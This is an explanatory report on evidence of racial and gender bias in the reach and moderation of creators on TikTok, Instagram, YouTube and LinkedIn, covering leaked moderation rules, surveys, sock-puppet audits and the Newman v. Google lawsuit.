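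| Only creators of the same group | 20% | 20% |
| Only creators of the same group | 10% | 10% |
| 60% Black after following a Black creator, 5% Black after following anyone else | 20% | 16% |

Complete sorting gives Black creators the same total as a random draw if they start with a proportionate share of follows. If they start with half that share, sorting preserves the shortfall. Faddoul's concern was that newcomers of color have little chance to catch up if the most-followed creators are White and following them leads only to other White creators. The mechanism requires only homophily, the tendency of people to follow people like themselves. In the last row, the suggestions are less segregated, yet Black creators lose a fifth of their exposure because more suggestions lead away from them than toward them. An auditor would therefore need to count suggestions in both directions. Faddoul's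 screenshots show that some suggestions matched, but not whether Black creators received fewer suggestions overall.

### Rules that limited reach

There is firmer evidence that TikTok deliberately limited some people's reach. In 2019 the German news site netzpolitik.org obtained moderation rules for users whom the company considered vulnerable to bullying. *TikTok curbed reach for people with disabilities* (Köver and Reuter) describes two restrictions. Moderators could mark a disabled person's video "Risk 4", which made it visible only in the country where it was uploaded. This cut a German user's potential audience from about a billion to at most 5.5 million. For people considered especially vulnerable, a different mark, "Auto R", removed a video from the For You feed once it passed a certain number of views.

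The rules gave facial disfigurement, autism and Down syndrome as examples, and moderators had about half a minute to judge each video. TikTok also kept a list of 24 "special users" and marked their videos "Auto R" regardless of content. Some of these users were disabled, some were fat, and many had a rainbow flag in their biographies or described themselves as lesbian, gay or non-binary. One of them, a 21-year-old who posted dance videos, learned about the list from the reporters. Reducing creators' reach without telling them, as TikTok did here, is called shadowbanning. A TikTok spokeswoman said that the company had meant well, had never intended the rules as a long-term solution and had replaced them.

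*TikTok Told Moderators to Suppress Posts by "Ugly" People and the Poor*, published by The Intercept in 2020, revealed another set of instructions. Moderators were to keep videos out of the For You feed if the person on screen had an "abnormal body shape", too many wrinkles or an eye disorder, among other traits. They were also to exclude videos filmed in slums, rural fields or run-down housing, though they could exempt beautiful natural scenery. In videos filmed in ordinary homes, they were to look for cracks in the walls. TikTok said the rules were a blunt early attempt to prevent bullying and were no longer in use when The Intercept obtained them. The Intercept's sources said the policy remained in use until at least late 2019. The bullying explanation fits these instructions poorly, since they don't mention bullying and justify the restrictions by the need to keep new users. It better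 fits the German documents, which discuss bullying at length.

None of the published criteria for limiting reach mentions race or ethnicity, so the documents aren't evidence that TikTok suppressed Black creators as a group. They do show that the company could secretly cap someone's audience and did so based on personal traits. Poverty can also act as a proxy for ethnicity, since a rule about cracked walls will affect an ethnic minority more where that minority is more likely to live in poor housing. Nobody outside TikTok can estimate how large that effect is, because The Intercept could not establish how widely moderators applied the rules.

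In June 2020, during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd, TikTok apologized to Black users who had "felt unsafe, unsupported, or suppressed", but did not confirm that suppression had taken place. It promised better moderation and appeals, a diversity council for creators and a portal to expand their opportunities. Supporters of Black creators had been changing their profile pictures to a raised black fist, according to BuzzFeed News' *The "Bubble Effect" Means You May Not See That Much Protest Content*. The reporter compared separate test accounts and saw fewer Black creators on one of them, so a single person's feed cannot show what the platform displays overall.

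### The 2021 filter and the dancers' strike

A year later, Ziggi Tyler, a creator with more than 340,000 followers, found an error while editing his profile in the Creator Marketplace, a service that connects creators with brands. Smith (2021) reported in The Independent that the form rejected "Black Lives Matter", "Black success" and "I am a Black man" as inappropriate, but accepted "pro-white" and "supporting white supremacy". Tyler then tried phrases about other groups, as followers had asked. According to TheGrio's *TikTok algorithm stops user from posting about BLM in viral video* (2021), the form accepted "Asian lives matter", "Latino lives matter" and "Arab lives matter".

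Tyler got a different result after changing only the name of the group in the phrase, which made this close to a controlled test. TikTok apologized and said it had fixed the problem. In a statement quoted by The Daily Dot, the company said that a filter for phrases associated with hate speech had ignored word order and had, for example, linked "black" with "audience", which contains "die". The explanation is plausible, but it requires that Tyler's text contained "audience" or a similar word each time and that the filter had no matching entries for "Asian", "Latino", "Arab" or "white". In that case, a rule presumably written to catch threats against Black people would have stopped Black people from describing themselves.

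The error is a clear case of different treatment, but it affected a profile form in a service that was still in an invitation-only trial, not the ranking of videos. The direct harm was to creators' chances of finding sponsors. TikTok pointed out that Black Lives Matter content had more than 27 billion views on the app. That total shows there was no general ban, but it doesn't show whether those videos got less exposure than comparable ones.

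Black dancers were also angry about credit that summer. They went on strike, declining to create new routines for a popular song, after years in which White creators had copied their dances and gained more from them. A well-known example is the Renegade, a dance created by Jalaiah Harmon, a Black teenager. When a copy gets more views than the original, two versions of the same work receive unequal exposure. The cause might be the ranking, the imitator's larger following or viewers' preferences, and the strike did not show which.

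### What creators report

Around the time of Tyler's video, The Star's *TikTok’s Black creators say unfair-treatment complaints ignored* (2021) described a 15-year-old Black creator with 675,000 followers whom TikTok had blocked from posting seven times in eight weeks. It also noted that creators of every background complain about moderation, and that it was hard to find data on whether Black creators' posts are taken down more often.

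Harris, Johnson and colleagues (2023) give the most detailed account in *Honestly, I Think TikTok has a Vendetta Against Black Creators*. In 2022 they recruited 12 Black creators, mostly in the United States, with 5,300 to 513,000 followers. They found most of them through hashtags, sounds and TikTok's recommendations, then interviewed each for 30 to 80 minutes about growth, income, harassment and suppression. Two researchers grouped the answers into themes.

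Most of the creators had received violation notices that they considered false, usually for hate speech, bullying or nudity. Kenan Clark, a comedian, said that TikTok flagged slang and African American English in his videos as hate speech. Tests of other text classifiers found the same kind of error. Folasade Kammen, who films her daily life, got notices about nudity or minors when she was teaching surfing, and later for "dangerous activity" when unhoused people appeared in her videos.

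Appeals did not always undo the harm. A video loses views while it is down, and several creators said this had slowed their growth. Darius Scott said he had won every appeal but still worried that he would lose his account because of the accumulated strikes. Interviewees also described coordinated reporting, in which a hostile audience flags a video until TikTok removes it again. A system that automatically removes heavily reported videos would disadvantage creators who attract racist hostility, even if it treated every report alike.

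For *Why Can't Black Women Just Be?* (2025), Williams, Chen and colleagues interviewed ten Black women and nonbinary creators, recruited between March and July 2024, about their theories of how identity affects moderation and reach. According to one such theory, which Karizat and colleagues had earlier named the "identity strainer", the algorithm filters out some identities and favors others. The interviewees felt that TikTok restricted Black creators to a narrow set of portrayals. If they are right, Black creators who depart from those portrayals could struggle to be seen even if average exposure were equal across ethnic groups. Measuring this would require comparing kinds of content within a group as well as comparing groups.

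Interviews are good for finding mechanisms that researchers might not have thought to look for, such as the views lost during a successful appeal, but they can't show how common a problem is. Harris and colleagues recruited only Black creators with at least 4,000 followers, so they had no comparison group and excluded anyone whose account never reached that size. They stopped recruiting when the same themes kept recurring, which is normal in this kind of research but doesn't show how common those experiences are among all Black creators.

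Ungless, Markl and Ross (2024), in *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities*, surveyed UK users who had posted on TikTok at least once, which makes it possible to compare groups. They recruited through Prolific, an online panel, sought extra LGBTQ+ respondents, and kept the 627 people who passed all three attention checks. They asked whether TikTok had removed respondents' posts and whether respondents believed it had suppressed any, giving very few views on a video as a possible sign of suppression. The survey's category of "controversial" content covered 13 topics, including swearing, politics and minority experiences.

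| Ethnic group | Respondents | Posted controversial content | Reported removal | Reported suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 45 | 48.9% | 13.3% | 20.0% |
| Black | 45 | 66.7% | 11.1% | 20.0% |
| Mixed or multiple | 21 | 61.9% | 28.6% | 33.3% |
| White | 511 | 49.7% | 12.3% | 12.5% |

Black respondents reported removals about as often as White ones, both overall and among those who had posted controversial content. However, in a regression that also included gender, sexuality and disability, White respondents' odds of reporting suppression were about half those of everyone else (95 percent confidence interval roughly 30 to 90 percent of the others' odds). The final model for removals did not include ethnicity. The suppression regression did not control for what people had posted, and the researchers selected its variables with a stepwise procedure, which tends to overstate the certainty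 of such findings.

The samples are also small. Nine of the 45 Black respondents reported suppression. If six had, their rate would have been close to that of White respondents. The high figures for people of mixed ethnicity are based on six reports of removal and seven of suppression. Ungless and colleagues describe the study as exploratory.

Differences in how often groups report moderation may partly reflect differences in what they post. Among straight respondents, men had about twice the odds of reporting removal or suppression as everyone else. Men had posted more political and potentially offensive content, which accounted for their higher rate of removals for such posts. The researchers found a similar contrast in Haimson and colleagues' earlier survey of several platforms. Conservative users reported many removals, typically of posts that broke the rules, whereas Black and trans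 users reported losing posts about their own experiences that followed the rules. Disabled respondents in the UK survey reported more removal and suppression than others, even after the analysis adjusted for controversial posts. Nonbinary respondents reported more of both than women, but there were only 24 of them.

Reports of removal deserve more trust than reports of suppression. TikTok notifies creators of a removal, and a successful appeal shows that the company accepted it had made a mistake. A creator who suspects suppression sees only a low view count and has to guess what the count would have been without suppression. Low counts often come in runs by chance. If each of a creator's videos has a one-in-five chance of flopping, independently of the others, there is a 47 percent chance of at least three flops in a row somewhere in 100 videos. About a third of the respondents who wrote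 in their own category of suppressed content said they were unsure why the suppression had happened.

Expectations also affect what people report. Nonbinary respondents were more likely than men to believe that TikTok censors social justice content, although the two groups didn't differ significantly in how often they reported posting such content or having it removed. News coverage, friends' stories or discrimination elsewhere may have shaped their beliefs. The higher rate of suspected suppression among ethnic minorities could therefore mean that TikTok limits their reach in ways that removals don't reveal, or that people with good reason to expect unfair treatment more readily blame it for a low view count. The survey can't distinguish these explanations because doing so would require impression counts from TikTok.

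### What outside audits can see

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers run controlled fake accounts and record what a platform shows them. This avoids some problems of self-reports because researchers choose what each account watches and can compare accounts that differ in only one respect. In the largest such audit of TikTok to date, which concerned politics, Ibrahim and colleagues recorded more than 280,000 recommendations over 27 weeks of the 2024 US election campaign.

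*Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* describes the work behind the team's own audit. Every week the researchers set up 21 new accounts on Samsung phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Each account watched up to 400 videos from either Democratic or Republican channels, then scrolled through the For You feed for six days, after which the researchers reset the phones. Lost connections and TikTok's bot detection ruined many runs, and only 323 of 567 met the team's standard.

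Accounts trained on Republican videos saw about 11.5 percent more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts saw about 7.5 percent more from the other side, most of it attacks on Democrats. The researchers built 48 models of what the feeds would have contained if likes, comments, shares and follower counts had driven the recommendations, and none explained the skew. Independent creators ran more of the Republican channels in the study, and officeholders ran more of the Democratic ones, which may have contributed to the difference.

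Researchers have not published a comparable audit of TikTok by creators' ethnicity. Several audits have varied the viewer's identity instead. *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms* (2025) used data from an experiment with profiles on Instagram, TikTok and YouTube that differed in age, mental health, gender and race (Black or White). That design can test whether Black and White teenagers see different videos, which is a question of viewer-side fairness. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of colonial content on YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, is closer to a creator-side audit. The researchers ran browsers set to Kyrgyz on machines in the country and collected recommendations from the home page, search results, autoplay and the sidebar. However, language is easier to record than ethnicity, and an audit of YouTube cannot show how TikTok ranks videos.

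An audit by creator ethnicity would need to establish the ethnicity of each video's creator. Suppose Black creators made 12 percent of the videos in a sample, and a labeling system missed a tenth of those videos and wrongly attributed 5 percent of the others to Black creators. The measured share would be 15.2 percent. Collecting 280,000 videos instead of 2,800 would not reduce that error. Asking creators how they identify would be more accurate, but those who agreed to answer might differ from those who didn't.

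Choosing a baseline for judging exposure is harder. A fake account can record the videos TikTok showed it and public figures such as plays and likes, but not the videos TikTok considered and didn't show, the posts moderators had already removed, or each video's total impressions. Ibrahim and colleagues matched political channels by followers and likes so that both sets were equally popular. An audit of creator fairness that did the same would miss any disadvantage that had already kept minority creators from gaining followers.

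Fake accounts also don't behave like real viewers. They can show how the feed responds to a scripted viewing history, but a creator's total exposure depends on the mix of real people watching. Researchers could get closer to the cause of exposure gaps by having creators of different ethnicities record the same script and post it from new accounts, though any gap in views would still reflect both how TikTok ranks the videos and how viewers react to them.

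Any audit result might soon be out of date. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) spent about nine person-months repeating earlier studies of what personalizes the For You feed. One of those studies, published in 2022, had found that following a creator affected the feed most, but in early 2025 watching a video had the strongest effect. The feeds of two accounts that behaved identically were on average only 10 percent similar, measured by shared hashtags, compared with 35 percent in the 2022 study. With differences that large, an auditor who compares only one pair of accounts could easily mistake noise for an effect.

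The change can't be attributed to the algorithm alone, because videos, trends and the interface had also changed, and Mosnar and colleagues had corrected some flaws in the earlier designs. TikTok banned five of the team's accounts during the study and 15 more afterward, and it banned accounts in Italy so quickly that the team had to give up there. When they requested the data TikTok held on their accounts, most of the likes and follows were missing, apparently because the bots had used the website instead of the mobile app. Their results also depended on how they measured similarity. An audit of creator ethnicity would face the same difficulties and would need repeating before anyone could treat its result as a lasting feature of TikTok.

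### Access to TikTok's own data

The European Union's Digital Services Act offers another route, because Article 40(12) requires very large platforms, including TikTok, to give qualifying researchers access to publicly available data for studies of systemic risks in the EU. Mosnar and colleagues, who had legal experts on the project, read it as also permitting bots in such research, even where a platform's terms forbid them. The act counts effects on non-discrimination among systemic risks, so a study of exposure by ethnicity could qualify. However, in October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's burdensome procedures often left researchers with partial or unreliable data.

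Later that month, rules took effect that let vetted researchers request data that platforms do not publish. Researchers apply through a national regulator, and for TikTok the Irish regulator decides. The data could in principle include impressions, eligible videos and moderation decisions, which researchers can't get from fake accounts. They would not automatically include creators' ethnicity, which TikTok may not record and which EU data protection law treats as sensitive. In a workable design, researchers would ask creators to state their ethnicity and consent to having it linked to their exposure data.

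Such a study would cover systemic risks in Europe, but most of the complaints come from the United States, where the recommender may since have changed. A joint venture took over TikTok's US operations in January 2026 and announced that it would retrain the recommendation algorithm on US users' data. It did not explain in the announcement how retraining would affect different groups of creators. Without an audit by ethnicity from before the takeover, researchers have no baseline for measuring any change.

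## Instagram and YouTube: company reviews and a discrimination lawsuit

Instagram and YouTube hold the impression logs and moderation records that outside auditors lack. In 2020, each promised to examine whether its systems served some groups of users worse than others. Black and Hispanic creators sued YouTube for discrimination the same year, and the judges had to decide what counts as evidence of unequal treatment.

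### Instagram's review

In June 2020, Instagram committed to reviewing how it might be underserving certain groups. That September, its head, Adam Mosseri, listed the changes made so far in *An Update on Our Equity Work*. He announced a new product group, the Equity team, which would look for bias in Instagram's products and work on algorithmic fairness with the company's Responsible AI team.

Some of the changes concerned verification, which Instagram grants to accounts it considers notable based on press coverage. Mosseri wrote that reviewers would now count more Black, LGBTQ+ and Latinx outlets as press. Instagram also removed an automated step that had moved accounts with large followings ahead in a queue of tens of thousands of requests a day. Under that step, any group with fewer followers would have waited longer. Verification is not a measure of reach, however, and Mosseri gave no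 figures on who had received it before or after the changes.

Instagram published its guidelines for which kinds of content can appear in places like Explore, its page of recommended posts. Creators could then find out why a type of post was ineligible, but not how often Instagram's systems applied the rules correctly or whether the mistakes affected some groups more than others.

In April 2021, Brooks, Houston and Wadsworth (2021) explained in the next update, *Equity updates*, that the Equity team had decided to start with the concerns of Black users. Many of the people the team spoke to felt their accounts had been held back, and some called this shadowbanning. The team traced the complaints to four sources: unexplained drops in likes and comments, policies that seemed to ignore a community's culture or history, confusing enforcement, and technical faults that looked like suppression.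 Some of these explanations are plausible, since low view counts can come in runs by chance. But they summarize conversations, and the update doesn't report that anyone compared the complaints with the accounts' impression records. Instagram promised tools that would tell people when it was limiting their reach.

Instagram had also introduced model cards. A model card is usually a short document that describes a model's purpose and performance, ideally for each group separately. Brooks and colleagues describe Instagram's version as a questionnaire that teams complete before launching a model, to make them consider its effects on particular communities. Teams used the cards before the 2020 US election, when temporary measures made misinformation and violent content harder to come across. One aim was to keep enforcement from falling disproportionately on any community. Such a questionnaire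 can prompt engineers to look for disparities, which they must then measure separately.

According to the update, an audit of the technology behind enforcement, recommendations and ranking was under way. Instagram published rules, procedures and a $25 million commitment to Black creators across Facebook and Instagram, but neither post gives figures for reach, removals or recommendations by race, so readers cannot calculate an exposure disparity from them. In November 2021, 17 months after Instagram announced its review, its parent company Meta was still examining whether its platforms treated users differently by race, according to MPR News' *Facebook will examine whether it treats Black users differently* (2021). Roy Austin Jr., Meta's vice president of civil rights, said that many members of marginalized communities felt their experience on the platforms was different.

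### Account suspensions and inferred race

In 2020, two current Facebook employees and one former employee told NBC News about the company's unreleased 2019 research on the software that disables Instagram accounts for bullying and other violations. Users whose activity suggested they were Black were about 50 percent more likely to lose their accounts than users whose activity suggested they were White, according to The Hill's *Facebook researchers say findings on racial bias were ignored by superiors*. The employees said managers told them to stop the research and not to share it with colleagues.

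The Daily Beast's *FB Execs Ignored Research Showing Instagram’s Algorithm Banned Black Users Much More* reports that the 50 percent gap came from a test of proposed rules. Instagram later adopted a modified version, which its researchers were not allowed to test, so the gap under the final rules could have been larger or smaller. Facebook, as Meta was then called, said that the method was flawed. Alex Schultz, its vice president of growth and analytics, denied that the company had ignored the research and told The Hill that it had set additional standards to make such work rigorous and ethical. A spokeswoman said the company was still investigating how to analyze its products by race responsibly.

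Losing an account is the most severe loss of exposure because it removes every post at once. But the press reports give only the relative gap of 50 percent, which doesn't show how many people the proposed rules would have affected. That gap could mean disabling 2 in every 1,000 accounts of apparently White users and 3 in every 1,000 accounts of apparently Black users, or 2 and 3 in every 100.

The way the researchers inferred race could distort the ratio in either direction. Errors unrelated to suspension would make the two groups look more alike. If 20 percent of the accounts classed as Black belonged to White users and 5 percent of those classed as White belonged to Black users, such errors would make a true gap of about 69 percent appear as 50 percent. But the errors may well have been related to suspension. For example, if the method relied on what people wrote about, it would mostly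 have identified Black users who discuss race, and a filter that misclassifies such posts would penalize them more than other Black users. The measured gap would then exaggerate the gap between Black and White users in general.

The ratio also doesn't show how many of the suspensions were mistakes. Human reviewers could have checked a random sample of disabled accounts from each group without knowing which group each account belonged to. A higher share of wrongful suspensions among Black users would have pointed to the rules or the software, while similar shares would have been a reason to look at other causes, such as hostile users reporting Black accounts more often.

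### Newman v. Google

YouTube faced similar accusations in *Newman v. Google*, a lawsuit that began in June 2020. By the first ruling, the plaintiffs were nine creators, each African American or of Mexican or Puerto Rican descent, who wanted to represent all creators in the same position. They alleged that YouTube's software profiled them by race and then restricted their videos, removed advertising from them, hid them from search results and kept them out of "Up Next", the panel of recommended videos.

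The claims about search and "Up Next" concerned exposure most directly, but the final complaint focused almost entirely on Restricted Mode, an optional setting that schools and other institutions use to screen out adult material. Software tags videos for exclusion based on signals such as titles and keywords, and human reviewers check videos that users have flagged. Tagged videos are hidden from people who have turned the setting on but stay visible to nearly everyone else.

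Google asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage, a US judge generally assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they make a legal claim plausible. The plaintiffs therefore had to support their claims without YouTube's internal records, which they could have demanded only if the lawsuit had continued.

Judge Lucy Koh of the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued the first ruling in *Newman v. Google LLC* in June 2021. The main discrimination claim relied on Section 1981, a federal law that gives everyone the same right to make and enforce contracts as White citizens. Plaintiffs must show that the discrimination was intentional and that they would not have suffered the harm but for their race. Koh found that the creators had offered little more than their belief that race was the reason. The creators also said that YouTube had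 admitted at a meeting in September 2017 that its filter targeted Black, LGBTQ+ and other minority users, which YouTube disputed. Koh held that even the plaintiffs' account described a fault in an algorithm rather than a decision to discriminate.

The creators also claimed that YouTube had violated their right to free speech under the First Amendment, which restrains only the government. They argued that YouTube's reach made it a kind of private government, and that Section 230, the law that shields platforms from many lawsuits over moderation, made its decisions acts of the state. Koh rejected both arguments. An appeals court had already held that YouTube's ubiquity does not make it a public body, and Section 230 doesn't require platforms to remove anything.

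One part of Koh's reasoning was weak. She noted that 169 of the 178 videos by one plaintiff, Denotra Nicole Lewis, remained viewable in Restricted Mode, and wrote that if race were the motive, she would expect the plaintiffs' videos to be largely unavailable. But discrimination can raise the restriction rate without making most videos unavailable. YouTube had restricted 5 percent of Lewis's videos. If it had restricted only 1 percent of comparable videos by White creators, hers would have been five times as likely to be restricted. Judge Vince Chhabria, who later took over the case, adopted Koh's analysis of intent but expressly excluded the lines containing this argument, without explaining why.

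In July 2022, Chhabria ended the federal claims in the *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss the Third Amended Complaint* (US District Court for the Northern District of California). The creators had added a chart comparing 33 of their restricted videos with unrestricted videos by White creators, but he did not think it made intentional discrimination plausible. He dismissed a claim under California's civil rights law for the same reason. The creators could still argue that YouTube had broken a contract, which would not require proof of intent. However, their complaint did not identify which promise YouTube had broken, despite being 217 pages long with more than 2,500 pages of exhibits. Chhabria allowed them to file another complaint of no more than 70 pages.

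The plaintiffs relied on a promise in YouTube's Community Guidelines, which state that the company applies its rules "to everyone equally" regardless of a creator's background. In the next ruling, from November 2022 (FindLaw's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss*), Chhabria explained what would breach this promise. Some plaintiffs alleged that YouTube had wrongly restricted more than half, or nearly all, of their videos. He replied that if users of all kinds suffer similar mistakes equally often, YouTube is not treating anyone differently. The chart could not show a difference in treatment because none of its links worked.

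In that complaint's strongest allegation, a YouTube employee said on the phone that the algorithm had rejected a gay creator's holiday special for advertising because it involved the "gay thing". Chhabria accepted this as a specific and plausible example of different treatment, but one advertising decision about one video could not support broad claims about removals, restrictions and advertising.

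After the creators filed a final version with a working chart, Chhabria (2023) asked for more argument in the June 2023 *Order re: Supplemental Briefing*. He invited Google to respond on 13 named videos and explain why the comparisons did not suggest racial discrimination. He told the company to assume that its contract barred it from considering race.

Chhabria dismissed the case for good that August, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss the Fifth Amended Complaint* (2023). He held that the creators had adequately alleged an enforceable promise of identity-neutral moderation. But YouTube had added the sentence containing that promise only between August and November 2021, so several of the restrictions, which dated from 2020 or earlier, could not have breached it. The alleged admissions from 2017 were also too old to reveal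 much about the current software. In machine learning, he wrote, "four years is an eternity", and the algorithm might since have become better or worse.

Chhabria called it plausible in general that YouTube's algorithm could discriminate by race. He dismissed the case because these plaintiffs had not alleged enough to suggest that it had happened to them, and he did not find that YouTube treats creators equally. He ordered both sides to keep the disputed videos online until any appeal was over. Eric Goldman, a law professor, wrote in *Court Doesn’t Expect YouTube to Moderate Content Perfectly* that an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had always been inevitable.

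### Why the chart of videos failed

The final chart compared 32 restricted videos by the plaintiffs with 58 unrestricted videos supposedly by White users. Chhabria found that 26 of the 58 came from large corporations, which the plaintiffs counted as White without a principled reason. The videos in many pairs also had little in common. One pair consisted of a creator's complaint that YouTube was sabotaging him and a tutorial on contacting YouTube Support. Another consisted of a discussion of the casting of a Black actress as the Little Mermaid and a video of a man playing a holiday-themed game.

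A few pairs of videos were more alike. Andrew Hepkins's boxing videos, which YouTube had restricted, resembled unrestricted ones by other channels, and Chhabria saw no obvious race-neutral difference between them. YouTube had also restricted Osiris Ley's tutorial on making realistic fake wounds, but not two equally graphic tutorials by a White creator. But the complaint gave no information about how YouTube treated these creators' other videos. The software might have restricted other gory tutorials by the White creator and allowed others by Ley, in which case it was merely inconsistent.

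The plaintiffs chose videos according to what had happened to them, a deeper problem that perfectly matched pairs would not have fixed. Comparing rates requires all four cells of the table below, and the chart filled only two.

| Videos in the chart | Restricted | Not restricted |
|---|---|---|
| By the plaintiffs | 32 | left out |
| By users presented as White | left out | 58 |

Any group could produce such a chart about any filter that makes mistakes. Suppose Black and White creators each upload 10,000 similar videos, and the software wrongly restricts a random 2 percent of each group's videos. Each group then has 200 wrongly restricted videos and 9,800 unrestricted ones. Black creators could easily find 32 of their own restricted videos and 58 similar unrestricted videos by White creators, and White creators could do the reverse. The chart would look equally damning whether the software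 discriminated heavily or not at all.

A fair test would need many more videos, selected before anyone knew which ones YouTube had restricted. If YouTube restricted 5 percent of White creators' videos and 7.5 percent of Black creators' videos, a study would need almost 1,500 videos from each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. It would need even more if many came from the same few channels, because one creator's videos tend to be similar.

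Outsiders could run this test because anyone can turn on Restricted Mode and check which videos disappear, whereas TikTok creators can only guess whether the app has limited their reach. Researchers could draw a random sample of boxing commentaries, code each for violence and language without knowing the creator's race, and then compare restriction rates by race.

The 2022 complaint briefly made a stronger comparison, alleging that YouTube had let certain "Preferred Creators" post full copies of videos that it restricted when a plaintiff posted them. Comparing identical videos avoids disputes about whether their content is similar enough. But the complaint did not identify those creators' race or other characteristics, so Chhabria could not tell whether they differed from the plaintiffs in race, channel size or something else.

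Even a well-designed test might not have won the case. Goldman reads the final ruling as rejecting both a small sample and general statistics about the whole site, and he wonders what evidence could suffice other than direct proof of individual discriminatory decisions. He thinks plaintiffs should have to meet a high standard. A service of YouTube's size makes many millions of moderation errors even with very high accuracy, and he argues that a statistician can always find some category of content that fares worse than another. This is a good objection to comparing boxing videos with makeup tutorials, but a much weaker one to a preplanned comparison of similar videos.

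A platform can be biased against more than one group at once. If a filter wrongly restricts 4 percent of videos by Black creators, 4 percent of those by gay creators and 1 percent of everyone else's, both groups have a valid complaint. This weakens another of Goldman's arguments, that platforms can't be biased against everyone. The law firm behind *Newman* had brought similar cases for conservatives and for LGBTQ creators, and he treats this as an admission that the claims cancel out.

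The chart also paired Ley's makeup tutorial on how to look like Donald Trump with two similar tutorials by White users. Ley's included references to the Ku Klux Klan and described lighter shades as white supremacy colors, apparently to mock white supremacists. Chhabria concluded that these jokes would readily explain why the software treated the video differently. That explanation defeats a claim that YouTube considered Ley's race, but it doesn't rule out a disparity in exposure. If minority creators joke about racism more often than White ones do, a filter that can't recognize mockery will restrict more of their videos, even if it applies the same rule to every creator. Text classifiers make a similar mistake when they misread slurs that speakers use in solidarity.

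### YouTube's survey of its creators

Creators' accounts of lost advertising income also lack that comparison. *Give everybody [..] a little bit more equity* (Kingsley, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 20 YouTube creators about demonetization, the partial or complete removal of advertising income from a video. Interviewees believed the software stereotyped videos about vulnerable groups, for instance by labeling them unsafe for children. Earlier research found that demonetization and appeals tend to happen in a video's first 24 to 48 hours, when it gets most of its views. Winning an appeal may therefore not undo the harm, as with removals on TikTok.

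Kingsley and colleagues also describe an audit in which creators tried to find out which keywords made LGBTQ videos lose advertising. The researchers did not repeat or verify this audit, and they present their own study as an account of perceptions, not an audit of the algorithm. They note that the alleged bias may depend on who a video is about as well as who made it, so comparing creators by identity alone could miss part of the effect. Their interviewees asked for reliable statistics on demonetization and its errors.

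YouTube can produce such statistics if it knows which demographic groups its creators belong to. In December 2020 it announced that it would invite creators to state their race, ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation. It said it would use the answers to examine how its search, recommendation and monetization systems treat work from different communities, and to look for patterns of hate and harassment. By linking the answers to its own records, the company could compare impressions, restrictions and lost advertising across groups, including for videos it had shown to very few people.

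The survey is voluntary, so its results could err in either direction. If Black creators with falling view counts are especially likely to take part, the survey will exaggerate any gap. If the creators who most distrust YouTube refuse to answer, it may understate the gap. YouTube could check for this by comparing the impression counts of creators who answered with those of creators who didn't.

YouTube's promise of equal treatment does not prevent this kind of check. In a footnote to his November 2022 ruling, Chhabria pointed out that YouTube had not promised to ignore users' characteristics, and that an algorithm might consider them to ensure equal treatment.

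### Studies of viewers and of the people shown

Some research on bias at YouTube concerns viewers instead of creators. For *Gender Bias in YouTube Exposure*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a sock-puppet audit with 160 accounts. Half were "male-coded" and mostly watched videos about cars, sports and gaming, while the other half were "female-coded" and mostly watched how-to and style videos and personal vlogs. Each account began with ten preselected videos, eight from its gendered categories and two about news and politics. It then clicked through 150 rounds of recommendations, keeping the same mix, while the researchers recorded what YouTube offered at each step.

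The two sets of accounts received political videos that differed in their issues, ideological leaning and the political figures and organizations they featured, and the recommendations formed distinct clusters. Tan and colleagues reproduced the gender differences with a simple collaborative-filtering model, so small differences in viewing can steer people toward different politics.

The audit measures fairness to viewers, and only to those with stereotyped tastes. The accounts watched different videos, both at the start and throughout the test, so the results show how YouTube responds to an interest in cars or makeup. A woman who watches mostly gaming videos would count as male-coded. To find out whether YouTube treats men and women with the same viewing history differently, researchers would have to compare accounts that differ only in stated gender.

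Differences between viewers' feeds also cannot show whether women who make videos get less exposure. Suppose that women make 40 percent of the eligible political videos and that male-coded and female-coded accounts are equally common. If male-coded accounts receive 20 percent of their recommendations from women and female-coded accounts receive 60 percent, the feeds are very different, but women still get 40 percent of the total. If both kinds of account receive 20 percent, viewers are treated alike, but women get half their proportionate share. A creator-side audit could use the same fake accounts, but it would have to record who made each recommended video and compare women's share of the recommendations with their share of the videos YouTube could have shown. Counting the women politicians who appear in the videos would not be enough, since a man may run the channel.

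The Eticas Foundation, a nonprofit that audits algorithms, found in *Auditing YouTube. Social media's treatment of migrants* that YouTube often depicts migrants and refugees negatively, mostly as non-White people crossing borders. It argues that such images dehumanize them and can affect how society treats them. Eticas also found that TikTok's recommendations varied little with users' attitudes to migration, but this finding again concerns what viewers receive rather than how people on screen are portrayed.

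Videos that portray a group negatively can still get a great deal of exposure. Television channels might draw millions of views with footage of crowded boats, while a Syrian baker who films daily life in Berlin gets a few hundred. Counting videos about migrants would make migration look highly visible, even though most of that attention would go to broadcasters. Migrants who took part in the Eticas study were concerned about being absent as well as misrepresented. Measuring that absence would mean identifying channels run by migrants and comparing their impressions with those of other channels on similar subjects and in the same languages.

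## LinkedIn: women who changed their profile gender to test reach

LinkedIn shows members how many impressions their posts receive, so creators can run their own tests. In 2025, dozens of women who suspected that the feed favored men ran such tests, and many reported large gains in reach after presenting themselves as male. Almost all of the tests compared one account's reach with its own recent reach, so it is hard to tell what caused the gains.

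### The same text on four accounts

That summer, the entrepreneurs Cindy Gallop and Jane Evans asked two men to join them in posting the same text at the same time. The women had more than 154,000 followers combined and the men about 9,400, but the men's posts got far more reach and engagement, according to Rosseinsky's *Do women really need to pretend they are men on LinkedIn*. Telford's Washington Post article, *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men*, reports that Gallop's post reached about 800 people, less than 1 percent of her followers. Both men got several thousand impressions.

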